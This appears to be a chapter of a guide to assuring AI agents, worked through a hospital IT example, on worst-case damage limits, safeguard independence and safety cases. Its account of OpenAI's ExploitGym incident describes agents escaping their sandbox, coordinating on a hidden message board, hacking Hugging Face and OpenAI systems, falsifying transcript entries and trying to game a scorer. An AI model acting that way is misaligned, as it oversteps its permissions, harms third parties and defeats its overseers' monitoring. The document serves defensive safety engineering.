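The list of assumptions is probably the most useful part. The figure of 25 computers depends on a technician being able to stop the agent within an hour, a machine enforcing the cap, the agent's login working at only one hospital, and the agent being unable to reach any shared server. Beside each assumption, the group writes who checks it, how often, and what happens if it is false. For the cap, an engineer might try once a week to make the agent update a 26th computer. If the update succeeds, the agent stops work until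 someone repairs the cap.

A reviewer can challenge a document like this without knowing every way the agent might fail, since one false assumption is enough to invalidate the figure. Raftari recommends similar measures: a statement of scope enforced by software, the narrowest access the task needs, checks before each run, and automatic stops. He presents them as proposals for researchers to test, so there is no evidence yet of how many incidents they would prevent.

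All of the arithmetic also assumes that the agent cannot give itself more access than the group gave it. That assumption could fail because an agent, unlike a faulty CrowdStrike update, can look for a way around a limit.

### How OpenAI's agents left their test environment

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using a set of 898 exercises called ExploitGym. It had switched off its usual filters to measure the models' full abilities, which left isolation as the main safeguard. Each agent worked in a sandbox with no direct internet access, and OpenAI intended the agents to have no contact with one another. However, they could install software through Artifactory, a shared service that used its own internet connection to fetch the software. OpenAI writes in its technical report that these controls "balanced security and utility" according to its understanding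 of the threat at the time.

If the isolation had held, the worst outcome would have been a spoiled test, but agents had already begun to get around it in training. In May, some agents that could not complete their tasks started leaving notes for one another in the shared service. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through that service, and an internal team noticed the notes and some of the forbidden access.

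On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym test and recognised the improvised message board, but advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents' activity brought down the shared service, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt it and blocked the routes they knew about. The leaders of the response did not understand the significance of the message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

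By 8 July the agents had found another way out and set up a new message board. Two days later, one of them found login credentials exposed on the internet for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

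Agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems, and by 19 July they had full administrator access to one of its research clusters. Hindustan Times quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell describing this as the loss of "a big chunk" of the company's computing infrastructure. OpenAI says the events did not affect customer data or its products.

### Why they did it

OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days at its premises examining the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had unsolvable exercises and looked for a way to make the automatic scorer accept a false solution. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the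 scorer worked.

The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers the scorer required. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained those answers too. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. A list of failures drawn up in June would probably not have included an attack on another company to learn about a check that did not exist. An effective limit on where the agents could connect would have stopped the attack even if nobody had foreseen it.

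The investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response. The researchers had more than 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them, though they describe those agents as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified. Wijk and colleagues saw only small tests of this technique but cannot rule out larger ones. The hospital group should therefore use equipment that its agent cannot alter to count the computers the agent has changed.

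### Who found the intrusion, and what changed

Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that language models sifting the company's security data had flagged the attack. Hugging Face limited the damage by closing the entry points, replacing the stolen credentials and rebuilding the affected machines, even though it did not know which model was behind the attack.

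On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems led the company to investigate. On 20 July, it found credentials that matched those stolen from Hugging Face, and it disclosed its involvement on 21 July. The alert came 11 days after the agents returned to the internet, a delay almost 800 times as long as the 20 minutes in the hospital calculation.

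OpenAI shut down the ExploitGym tests, locked away the model mainly responsible, removed the shared service from its research sandboxes and paused some training. High-risk work now runs behind two separate layers of network controls. Monitors must read the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, during all training and evaluation that involves tools. OpenAI is also training its agents to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible.

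OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, but the company made this estimate after using what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors. Under its new procedure, it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 that the alert is false. An hour is much better than 11 days, but the hospital agent could damage 3,600 computers in that time, at 60 a minute. OpenAI says it is working towards automatic shutdowns for the most severe cases.

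It also found that the instructions and software it uses in its products can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in these tests. That would probably prevent many incidents, but it does not make the worst outcome proportionally less severe. If seven agents had attacked instead of 700, they could still have shared whatever any one of them discovered.

A written list of assumptions might have helped OpenAI, because the assumption that agents could not reach the internet was false by 26 May. The list would also have needed to say that the tests must stop if agents reached the internet. Without that rule, the staff who saw the message board in June could have read the list and still let the test continue.

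Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers do not expect stronger security controls alone to prevent escapes. A worst-case calculation should therefore include what happens if the agent's limits fail, much as nuclear regulators now consider accidents beyond the design basis.

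If every limit holds, the agent can damage at most 25 of the hospital group's computers. If the cap fails, it could damage all 500 computers in one hospital in under nine minutes. If it can also log in elsewhere, it could damage 1,200 before a technician cuts it off, and all 5,000 if nobody does. How likely these limits are to fail together depends on what they have in common. The group can also prepare for damage to all 5,000 computers with backups kept off the network, paper prescription forms and a switch that physically disconnects the agent, which, like the portable pumps, are useful whatever has gone wrong.

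### Test environments that were already open

Other developers had incidents in which the agents did not have to break out. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that it had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that its models had hacked three organisations. The models' instructions described a simulation, but an outside firm had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected to the internet. In September the company disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which it had missed because its first review left out some runs.

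Meta reported in August that one of its models had hacked another company after a similar error in tests run by the security firm Irregular. Irregular also ran the tests in which Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, once by guessing a password and twice with credentials it found in a public repository. Google says Gemini stopped in all three cases, but it had already gained access.

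A calculation that assumed "no internet access" would have been wrong in these tests before the agent did anything. Checking that assumption takes less work than defending against an agent that breaks out, because an engineer can try to reach an outside website from the test environment before each run. Raftari argues that someone must also verify the boundary while the agent is working. In the hospital group, someone would try the agent's login at the other nine hospitals before each night's work.

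### What tight limits cost

Every limit makes the agent less useful. The hospital agent could update all 5,000 computers in 83 minutes without the cap, but the cap holds it to 200 in an eight-hour night, so each hospital takes three nights and the whole group takes 30. A nurse at another hospital who forgets her password at 2 a.m. has to find a technician because the agent cannot log in there.

A month is too long to wait for an urgent security update. The group could let a senior technician raise the cap to 250 computers an hour for one named update, after that update has run on 25 computers for a day. The agent would then need 20 hours of work to update all ten hospitals, and the worst outcome within the 20 minutes would rise to 250 computers. The technician must raise the cap from an account that the agent cannot use, or the agent could eventually raise it itself.

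Limits can also obstruct people trying to reduce harm. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked its requests because the data contained real attack commands, so it had to run an openly available model on its own computers. OpenAI reports that its new controls have required substantial engineering work and delayed its research at significant cost. The shared service through which its agents got out existed because many tasks required them to install software.

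The group can preserve more of the agent's usefulness by reserving the tightest limits for actions whose harm would be permanent or spread fast. An agent that only reads log files and suggests repairs needs little more than protection for the data in those files. One that moves old files to a safe store can work quickly if staff can move them back. Deleting files, restarting clinical machines and changing several hospitals at once need much stricter limits, but these are also some of the tasks where a fast agent would save the most work. If the group finds that an agent with tolerable limits saves its technicians only an hour a night, it may reasonably decide not to use one.

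## Fault tolerance and the independence of safeguards

The hospital group's agent can damage at most 25 computers if all the group's limits hold. But fault tolerance, the requirement borrowed from aviation and spaceflight, assumes that at least one safeguard has failed.

### The rules in three industries

The rules differ in how many failures a designer has to assume:

| Where the rule applies | Failures the designer assumes | What must remain true |
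|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants (10 CFR 50, Appendix A) | Any one component of a safety system | The system can still perform its safety function |
| Large aeroplanes in the US (14 CFR 25.1309) | Any one failure, however unlikely | No catastrophe results, and any combination of failures that would cause one is "extremely improbable" |
| NASA's crewed spacecraft | At least one, and more where the safety analysis calls for it | No catastrophe results, even without emergency equipment |

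Designers of nuclear plants assume that a component of the safety system fails during the accident the system is meant to handle. For example, they assume that the largest cooling pipe breaks and that one emergency pump then fails to start. Under Appendix A, several failures with a single cause count as one failure, so if one fire could disable two pumps, the design has to survive losing both. Aviation adds a limit on probability because a single-failure rule alone would permit a design in which two common faults together crash the aeroplane. NASA also requires the design to tolerate at least one inadvertent action by an operator.

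The hospital group can apply the nuclear rule without listing the ways its agent can fail. The group treats any harmful behaviour by the agent as the accident, whatever the cause, and then supposes that each safeguard in turn has failed. This requires only a list of the safeguards, which is short. Suppose two safeguards can prevent a severe error from causing the loss of several hospitals. A second AI model checks each command before the agent runs it, and the network accepts the agent's login at only one hospital a night. If either safeguard fails, the other can still prevent the loss, so the design passes. It would not pass NASA's old rule for shuttle cargo, which assumed two failures.

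A safeguard can also fail without anyone noticing. The FAA's rule now covers catastrophes that need only two failures, one of which could stay hidden for more than one flight. Among other things, the manufacturer must show that the chance of the hidden failure being present is no more than 1 in 1,000. Suppose the hospitals' login limit breaks about once every 1,000 nights, perhaps because someone changes a network setting. If staff test it every 30 nights, a break will go unnoticed for about 15 nights on average, so the limit will be missing about 1.5% of the time. If they test it before each night's work, it will be missing less than 0.1% of the time.

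### Stopping safely and continuing safely

The safe response to a fault is often to stop. A lift's brakes clamp when the power fails, because a stationary lift is safe. Engineers call this design fail-safe. An aeroplane over the Atlantic can't stop, so it has to be fail-operational, meaning it can carry on after a fault. The three reactors that melted down at Fukushima needed both kinds of design. They shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, and the plant could not keep cooling it.

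An agent halfway through a task can pose the same problem. Suppose the hospital agent is moving the prescribing system to a new server. It has switched off the old server and copied half the records when a technician sees something alarming on the monitoring screen and cuts the agent off. The agent can do no more damage, but the doctors have no prescribing system and the technician doesn't know which records are missing.

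The group can avoid much of this by dividing jobs into steps that each end in a safe state. In this case, the agent would leave the old server running until the new one had passed a test. Some network equipment similarly returns to its old settings unless someone confirms the new ones within a few minutes. The program that restores the old state has to be separate from the agent, since a technician may have just cut the agent off. Some jobs have no safe halfway point, and the group should allow those only when someone on duty could finish them by hand.

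The stop control should also work without the agent's cooperation. OpenAI has built a central control that halts further output from its research models within 35 seconds of a command, without relying on each task's own shutdown procedure. With such a control, the hospital agent, working at 60 computers a minute, could still update 35 computers before it was halted, but it could not prevent the stop by ignoring a request to finish.

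### Failures with a shared cause

Redundancy means having more than one part that can do the same job, such as two emergency pumps. Its value depends on how often the parts fail together. Suppose the agent makes a severe error in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, the highest rate still plausible after its trial, and the check and the login limit each miss 1 severe error in 100. If the misses are independent, multiplying the three rates gives 1 multi-hospital loss in 100 million tasks, or one in 137 years. This meets the group's target, which allows about 1.4 in 100 million.

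But suppose both safeguards use the group's inventory. The check looks up what each machine supports, and the network looks up which machines belong to the hospital where the agent is working. All ten hospitals share one server, but someone has recorded it as an ordinary office machine at the first hospital, so the check finds no reason to block a restart and the network lets the agent log in. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once.

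Engineers often estimate the effect with the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming proposed for nuclear plants in the mid-1970s. Beta (β) is the share of a safeguard's failures whose cause also defeats the other safeguard. If each safeguard misses a proportion *q* of severe errors, the chance that both miss the same one is

β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)²

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers separate failures that coincide by chance. With *q* at 1 in 100 and β at 10%, shared causes contribute 0.001 and coincidences only 0.000081. Together, the safeguards therefore miss about 1 severe error in 925, instead of 1 in 10,000. At that rate, the group would have about 1.1 multi-hospital losses in 10 million tasks, or one every 13 years, which is roughly eight times the target rate. To meet the target, the group would need a β of about 0.4% or less.

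For hardware, engineers estimate β from operating records or checklists, and values between 1% and 10% are typical. Nobody has comparable records for the safeguards around AI agents, so the 10% is only an illustration. The model also crudely assumes that a shared cause always defeats every safeguard. But it shows that even a small overlap in the causes of failure can account for most of the probability that all the safeguards fail together.

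### Why the number of safeguards misleads

Suppose the group adds a third safeguard that also misses 1 severe error in 100. If all three failed independently, the group would expect one multi-hospital loss in nearly 14,000 years. If 10% of misses have a cause that defeats all three, adding the third safeguard lengthens the interval only from 12.7 years to 13.7.

Diversity, which means using parts that do the same job in different ways, would help the group much more than a third safeguard that relies on the same inventory. The group could give the login limit its own list of machines, which a different team would compile from the network's wiring records. If that reduced β to 1%, the two original safeguards would give one loss in about 69 years, which still falls short of the target.

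Aircraft designers have learned from accidents that a single failure can disable several redundant systems at once. The DC-10 airliner had three hydraulic systems to move its control surfaces. In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart in flight. The damage drained all three systems, whose pipes ran close together in the tail, and more than 110 of the 296 people aboard died in the crash landing.

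A count of safeguards also doesn't show which failures each one covers. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs commands in a sandbox that restricts its access to files and the network. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that these restrictions prevent a large class of bad behaviour but leave some harmful actions possible. For those, the company relies on training the model to use its access as the user intended. The sandbox gives no protection if the agent misuses a file it is allowed to change, so an approver should not count it as a safeguard against that failure. Likewise, the login limit does not protect a patient whose monitor the agent restarts at the hospital where it is allowed to work.

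### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Diversity is harder to achieve in software than in pumps. In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software very reliable by having separate teams write the same program and deciding each answer by a vote among their versions. They thought the teams' mistakes might be independent.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked separately, using the same specification. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran every version on a million random inputs.

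The versions were good individually, and six of them never failed. But on 1,255 of the inputs, at least two versions failed together, about ten times as many as expected if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. Programmers who had never met got the same difficult cases wrong, sometimes through different mistakes. The experiment used one problem and student programmers, so its figures may not apply to other software. Using several versions may still be useful, but multiplying their failure rates makes them look more reliable than they are.

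Two AI models may have even more in common than two students, since developers train them by similar methods on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choices among the three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. In another dataset, of 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

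Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the software company Writer, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. Buying the hospital's checking model from another supplier therefore does not guarantee that it will make different mistakes.

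An approver can't use the 60% as a value for β. It measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, whereas β depends on how often one model is wrong because of something that also misleads the other. Errors in the answer key could also inflate the figure, since two models that both give the right answer could be counted as making the same mistake. This would affect the most accurate models most.

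Another difficulty in such comparisons is that two accurate models often agree simply because both are usually right. To address this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from an existing measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both would be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results would match on 82%. If the results actually match on 91%, the models are halfway between chance and perfect agreement, and they score 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for each model's confidence.

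Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more capable models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions than on easier ones, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

Similarity also affects how models judge one another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the free-text answers of 39 others. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One judge rated a small model from its own family 71% correct and a more capable model from another developer 67% correct. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small model scored 41% and the other model 51%. Kim and colleagues found that such errors arise directly when a judge marks a wrong answer as correct because it would have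 given the same answer. The hospital's checking model could approve a dangerous restart in the same way.

Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, and the models tested are now old. None of the studies tested whether models could stop an agent from breaking a server. Greater similarity also doesn't always make a pair of models less safe. If newer models missed half as many severe errors while β rose from 10% to 15%, the number of errors missed for shared reasons would fall by a quarter. Still, the evidence is strong enough that anyone who claims two models fail independently should have to prove it. If the group replaced its login limit with another AI check, and half of the AI checks' misses had a shared cause, it would expect a multi-hospital loss about every three years.

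### A technician as the other check

People and AI models may differ more from each other than two models do. Radpour (2026) argues in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* that an imperfect AI system can therefore make people safer. A model doesn't get tired at night or grow used to a risk after months of routine work. The essay responds to a benchmark paper that judged models unsafe because none exceeded 70% accuracy at recognising laboratory hazards. If a researcher notices 80% of hazards and an AI assistant notices 70%, Radpour calculates that both would miss only 6%, or 20% of 30%. Even if the researcher is tired and notices only half the hazards, the pair would miss 15%, less than the 20% that an alert researcher would miss alone.

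The calculation is valid only if the errors are independent. The two accuracy figures alone are consistent with any joint miss rate from zero, if the assistant caught everything the researcher missed, to 20%, if it caught none of it. Radpour also cites a medical study in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. This supports the claim that people and AI can complement each other, although the size of the benefit may be different in hospital IT work.

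Radpour recognises that the benefit disappears if people defer to the AI uncritically. A technician approving the agent's commands at 3 a.m. might gradually stop reading those that the checking model has passed. The hospital would then appear to have two checks but would really have only the model, which misses 30% on Radpour's figures. The technician could judge each command before seeing the model's verdict, though this takes longer. The group could also insert a few harmless test commands that should be refused, and count how many the technician and the model each catch and how many both miss.

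The essay is about AI that advises people, and it treats unnecessary warnings mainly as an inconvenience. An agent that acts can also create new hazards. Radpour's argument therefore supports using AI to check the technicians' work, or technicians to check the agent's, but it does not support giving the agent more permissions.

### Simple guards

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, are more sceptical of combining complex components, because they see no feasible way to validate that such components fail independently. Safety engineers traditionally want an almost complete understanding of how a critical component behaves, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider impossible for current AI. They would instead trust the AI component as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards, some of which engineers can verify by conventional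 methods.

One of their examples is a geofence, which keeps an aircraft within a permitted area. A geofence uses only the aircraft's position and the boundary, so engineers can check it without understanding the software that plans the flight. Similarly, the hospital group's login limit depends only on where the agent is trying to log in, not on whether a command is sensible.

A guard this simple also makes the arithmetic easier to defend. In 2012 Bev Littlewood and Rushby analysed systems in which one safeguard might be perfect, meaning it would never fail at its task. A guard is either perfect or not, though engineers may not know which, so they can multiply the other safeguard's miss rate by the probability that the guard is imperfect without assuming that the two fail independently.

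In the hospitals, severe errors get past the AI check in about 1 in every million tasks. If engineers are 99% confident that the login limit has no flaw, the average risk is at most 1% of that, or 1 in 100 million per task. This is the same figure as before, but the group no longer needs to know β. It does need good grounds for that 99% confidence, which a reviewer can look for in one login rule and its settings. The average combines a 99% chance that the limit always works with a 1% chance that it has a flaw, in which case the group could lose several hospitals about every 16 months.

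Simple guards can protect only against dangers they can detect. A self-driving car's guard has to locate other vehicles, which usually requires AI, so Bloomfield and Rushby accept that engineers must sometimes place some trust in AI. Judging whether a restart would interrupt a patient's treatment poses a similar problem, because it depends on what is happening in the ward. A list of permitted machines helps, but someone has to keep it correct.

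Guards can also fail in two ways, by letting a dangerous action through or by blocking a harmless one. Blocking is usually the safer failure. If the login limit wrongly blocks the agent, an ordinary update is delayed until the next night. But during an attack on the hospitals, blocking an urgent security update could do serious harm, so the group needs a way for technicians to install it themselves.

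In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) complain that the focus of assurance tends to shift from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", and argue that it should shift from "safe AI" to "safe use of AI" instead. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the British consultancy wrote for the UK's nuclear regulator, also recommends considering the whole system before analysing the hazards of the AI component. This advice is practical for a hospital, which can inspect its own network but not how its supplier trained the model.

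### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) sets out four layers of protection: the alignment of the model, sandboxing, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. If one layer fails, the company expects the others to prevent harm, limit it or alert staff. In August it had grouped its safeguards under the three principles of monitoring, alignment and security measures, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. The number of layers therefore depends partly on how the company groups its measures.

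Alignment, the model's trained tendency to behave as its developer intends, can reduce how often the other three layers have to act, but it is not a safeguard. An approver would want to know how often those three layers fail together.

OpenAI continuously tests the sandbox by having teams of its strongest models try to escape, which provides useful evidence about one layer. It also evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient at each stage of a model's development. But showing that the safeguards are independent would require more specific evidence, such as a comparison of how often monitoring misses escapes that the sandbox failed to prevent and how often it misses other misbehaviour.

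Two incidents provide a little evidence of this kind. On 20 September 2026, a model in training used a faulty network setting to reach the internet. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Monitoring therefore caught a failure in the network controls. In the July incident, both the sandbox and the staff's response to the warnings failed. OpenAI has improved its monitoring since then, but one success is not enough to estimate a rate.

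The layers may also share causes of failure. OpenAI acknowledges that monitoring works better when a model's written reasoning reveals that it intends to cheat. A training fault that gives a model a hidden aim could weaken both alignment and monitoring, because the model might misbehave and also leave that aim out of its reasoning.

The monitors are partly AI models themselves. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* describes a monitoring system that begins with detectors of suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. An AI reviewer then reads the model's recent reasoning and actions, and an investigative agent examines anything the reviewer flags. These stages use different information, which is a form of diversity, but the reviewer and the investigator could share the blind spots that Kim and colleagues measured. OpenAI's largest training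 runs have one fewer stage because they skip the initial detectors.

Where OpenAI uses the initial detectors, it sends a random 5% of the activity they pass for further review, which could help to measure the overlap. If the reviewer finds problems in that sample, the company can estimate how many the detectors miss. It could also have people examine a random sample of the activity that both the detectors and the reviewer passed, which would reveal problems that both miss. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR and three other outside organisations have agreed to assess OpenAI's alignment work and safeguards, and their reports are still to come.

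### When the agent looks for a way past

The rules for aeroplanes and reactors work best for faults that occur at random. An agent that tries another route after each refusal is more likely to get past the safeguards than a random fault is, even if every safeguard works as well as its makers claim.

Suppose a safeguard stops 99 of every 100 attempts. A single random fault has a 1% chance of getting past it, but an agent that makes 50 attempts, each different enough to have its own 1% chance, gets past about 40% of the time. If the agent can keep what it gained from beating one safeguard while it works on a second one like it, it needs about 200 attempts on average to beat both, compared with 10,000 if every attempt had to get past both together.

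The agent's persistence is a common cause of safeguard failures, because an unfinished task leads it to test every safeguard in its way. What it learns at one safeguard may help it get past the next, as when one password opens two systems. Separate copies of an agent don't provide independence either if they can share what they find, as OpenAI's agents did in July. A fixed β describes this poorly because the overlap in failures depends on how capable the agent is and how long it keeps trying. A β estimated from random faults could be far too low.

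The single-failure rule still gives the group a useful exercise if the group changes one assumption. It should suppose that the agent has defeated a safeguard and kept everything it could gain by doing so, rather than that the safeguard has merely stopped working. If the checking model runs under an account that can also change the login limit, an agent that took over that account would defeat both safeguards. A failure test that only switched off the checking model would not reveal this connection.

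The group can also limit the number of attempts, as a bank does when a cash machine keeps a card after several wrong PINs. If the network cuts the agent off after three refusals, its chance of getting past a safeguard that stops 99 in 100 attempts falls from 40% to about 3%. The agent will sometimes be refused for an innocent reason, such as an out-of-date permission, and its work will then wait until a technician investigates. This will be annoying on a busy night, and the technicians may want to raise the limit to 20 refusals, which would increase the agent's chance to about 18%.

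Finally, the group should check whether the agent can change anything that its safeguards rely on. For example, if the login limit uses the inventory and the agent can edit the inventory, the agent could add a machine to the list it is allowed to reach, either by mistake or deliberately. This access might seem efficient because the agent visits every machine anyway and could correct inventory mistakes as it finds them.

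## Writing the safety case and having it reviewed

The hospital group now has acceptance criteria, a worksheet of failures, a trial record and a calculation of how far damage could spread. Each covers only part of the question, so an approver who reads them all still has to work out whether together they justify using the agent. A safety case combines them into one argument. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965.

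### The parts of a safety case

Suppose a householder wrote a safety case for a gas cooker. The top claim would be that the cooker is safe to use in this kitchen. The householder would break this into sub-claims that are easier to check: a device cuts off the gas if the flame goes out, and an alarm warns the household of a leak. Each sub-claim needs evidence, such as the record of a test in which the alarm sounded. The householder also has to explain why the evidence supports the sub-claim. For example, a laboratory test of the alarm supports the sub-claim about leaks only if leaking gas would reach the alarm in this kitchen.

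Many doubts arise at that last point. A defeater is a specific doubt that would weaken or overturn a step in a safety case. For example, a reviewer might notice that the installer mounted the alarm near the floor, although natural gas rises. The test record is still accurate, but it no longer supports the claim. Moving the alarm to the ceiling removes this defeater. Some doubt will remain, such as the chance that the alarm breaks between monthly tests, and someone has to judge it small enough to accept.

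Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method requires safety case authors to keep looking for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument, until no credible doubt could change the conclusion. This standard is hard to meet for an AI agent, because there is a credible doubt that almost any agent might fail in a way nobody has thought of.

### A case for the hospital agent

The group's top claim could be that, for the next 12 months and within its operating limits, the agent will cause the loss of clinical systems at more than one hospital at once no more than once in 100 years on average. Harm inside a single hospital would need its own claim. The main branch might look like this:

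| Sub-claim | Evidence | A defeater to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent at work is the one the group tested | Contract with the supplier, record of settings | The supplier changes the model without changing its name |
| Every listed failure has a safeguard that works | Worksheet, fault tree, tests of the safeguards | Two safeguards use the same inventory |
| Whatever the agent does, the damage stays within one hospital | List of permissions, nightly login tests, attempts to make a failure spread | The agent finds an administrator's password |
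| Staff will notice if any of this stops being true | Weekly test of the cap on updates, unannounced drills | The monitoring screen freezes at night |

The third sub-claim, that damage stays within one hospital, must cover unlisted failures. The worksheet can't support it, so the argument has to start from what the agent can reach.

Even then, the fact that the agent's login works at only one hospital does not prove that the damage stays within that hospital. The author must also state that no machine within the agent's reach supports another hospital. Writing this down would expose the shared login server as a problem, and the sub-claim is false until the group puts that server out of the agent's reach.

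The administrator's password is harder to deal with. The group could require a physical key for every administrator login and have an engineer try to log in without one. A technician might still leave a key plugged in, so the board would have to accept that doubt or find another safeguard.

A reviewer can also see that the group's risk estimate depends most on the assumed 99% confidence that the login limit has no flaw. At that confidence, the group estimates at most 1 multi-hospital loss in 100 million tasks, which is within its risk limit of about 1.4. If the reviewer thinks the engineers' evidence justifies only 95% confidence, the figure rises to 5 in 100 million, more than three times that risk limit.

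The author also has to decide what counts as part of the system. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Austin Long (2026), a doctoral student at the University of York, explains that a boundary that is too narrow leaves out risks the designer is responsible for, while one that is too wide includes risks the designer can't control. If the hospitals' boundary leaves out the admissions program, every sub-claim in the table could be true and a patient could still wait in a corridor because of the note about bed 4.

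### OpenAI's guidelines for training

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring safety cases earlier, while a model is still in training. Any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for actions that score well, would need structured safety documents to continue. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

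The documents should cover alignment training, containment and monitoring:

- For alignment training, people and AI agents check the training exercises for flaws that would reward cheating. They also track whether the model recognises tests. Automatic graders must not see the model's written reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, because the model might then learn to evade the monitors that read it.
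- For containment, teams use versions of the model from the training run to attack its own sandbox. The company also keeps records of what the agents did in a form that nobody can alter.
- For monitoring, the system should catch as many known kinds of misbehaviour as possible. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert by a deadline, the affected run pauses automatically.

Bu Shuqing, of the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the internal review in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Another employee looks for weaknesses in the case, assesses the risk separately and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run.

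The leaders in charge of the run are accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews, and auditors should have enough access to check it. If staff find a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, they must immediately start the procedure for pausing all affected runs.

Giving each person a veto makes sense when continuing by mistake would be much worse than waiting by mistake. But three people with vetoes provide three separate checks only if they don't all rely on the same summary, because a summary that omits a failed test will mislead all three.

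The automatic pause would not have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face, because staff responded to the alert on 27 June and let the test continue. The rule about invalidated cases might have prevented it, because the agents' escapes in May would have contradicted any claim that the sandbox contained them. Someone would still have had to notice the contradiction and start the pause.

The guidelines also ask authors to account for residual risk. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz worries that the guidelines rely on enumeration, which again raises the problem of the incomplete list. He would also like the board and technical staff to have vetoes, and an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard prevented it. Still, he thinks full implementation would greatly improve on current practice.

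The Indian Express points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement-learning training, not a model's use inside the company or by customers. In November OpenAI wrote that a model also needs a safety review before internal use and another before customer use. A hospital could use a supplier's safety case as evidence about the model, but it would not cover the hospital's own login limit or admissions program.

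### DeepMind's argument about scheming

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, by Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues, describes their full outside review of a safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025, in a paper by Mary Phuong and colleagues. Scheming means that a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm in this way when staff used it inside the company.

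The argument has two premises:

- A misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is knowledge of itself and its surroundings.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

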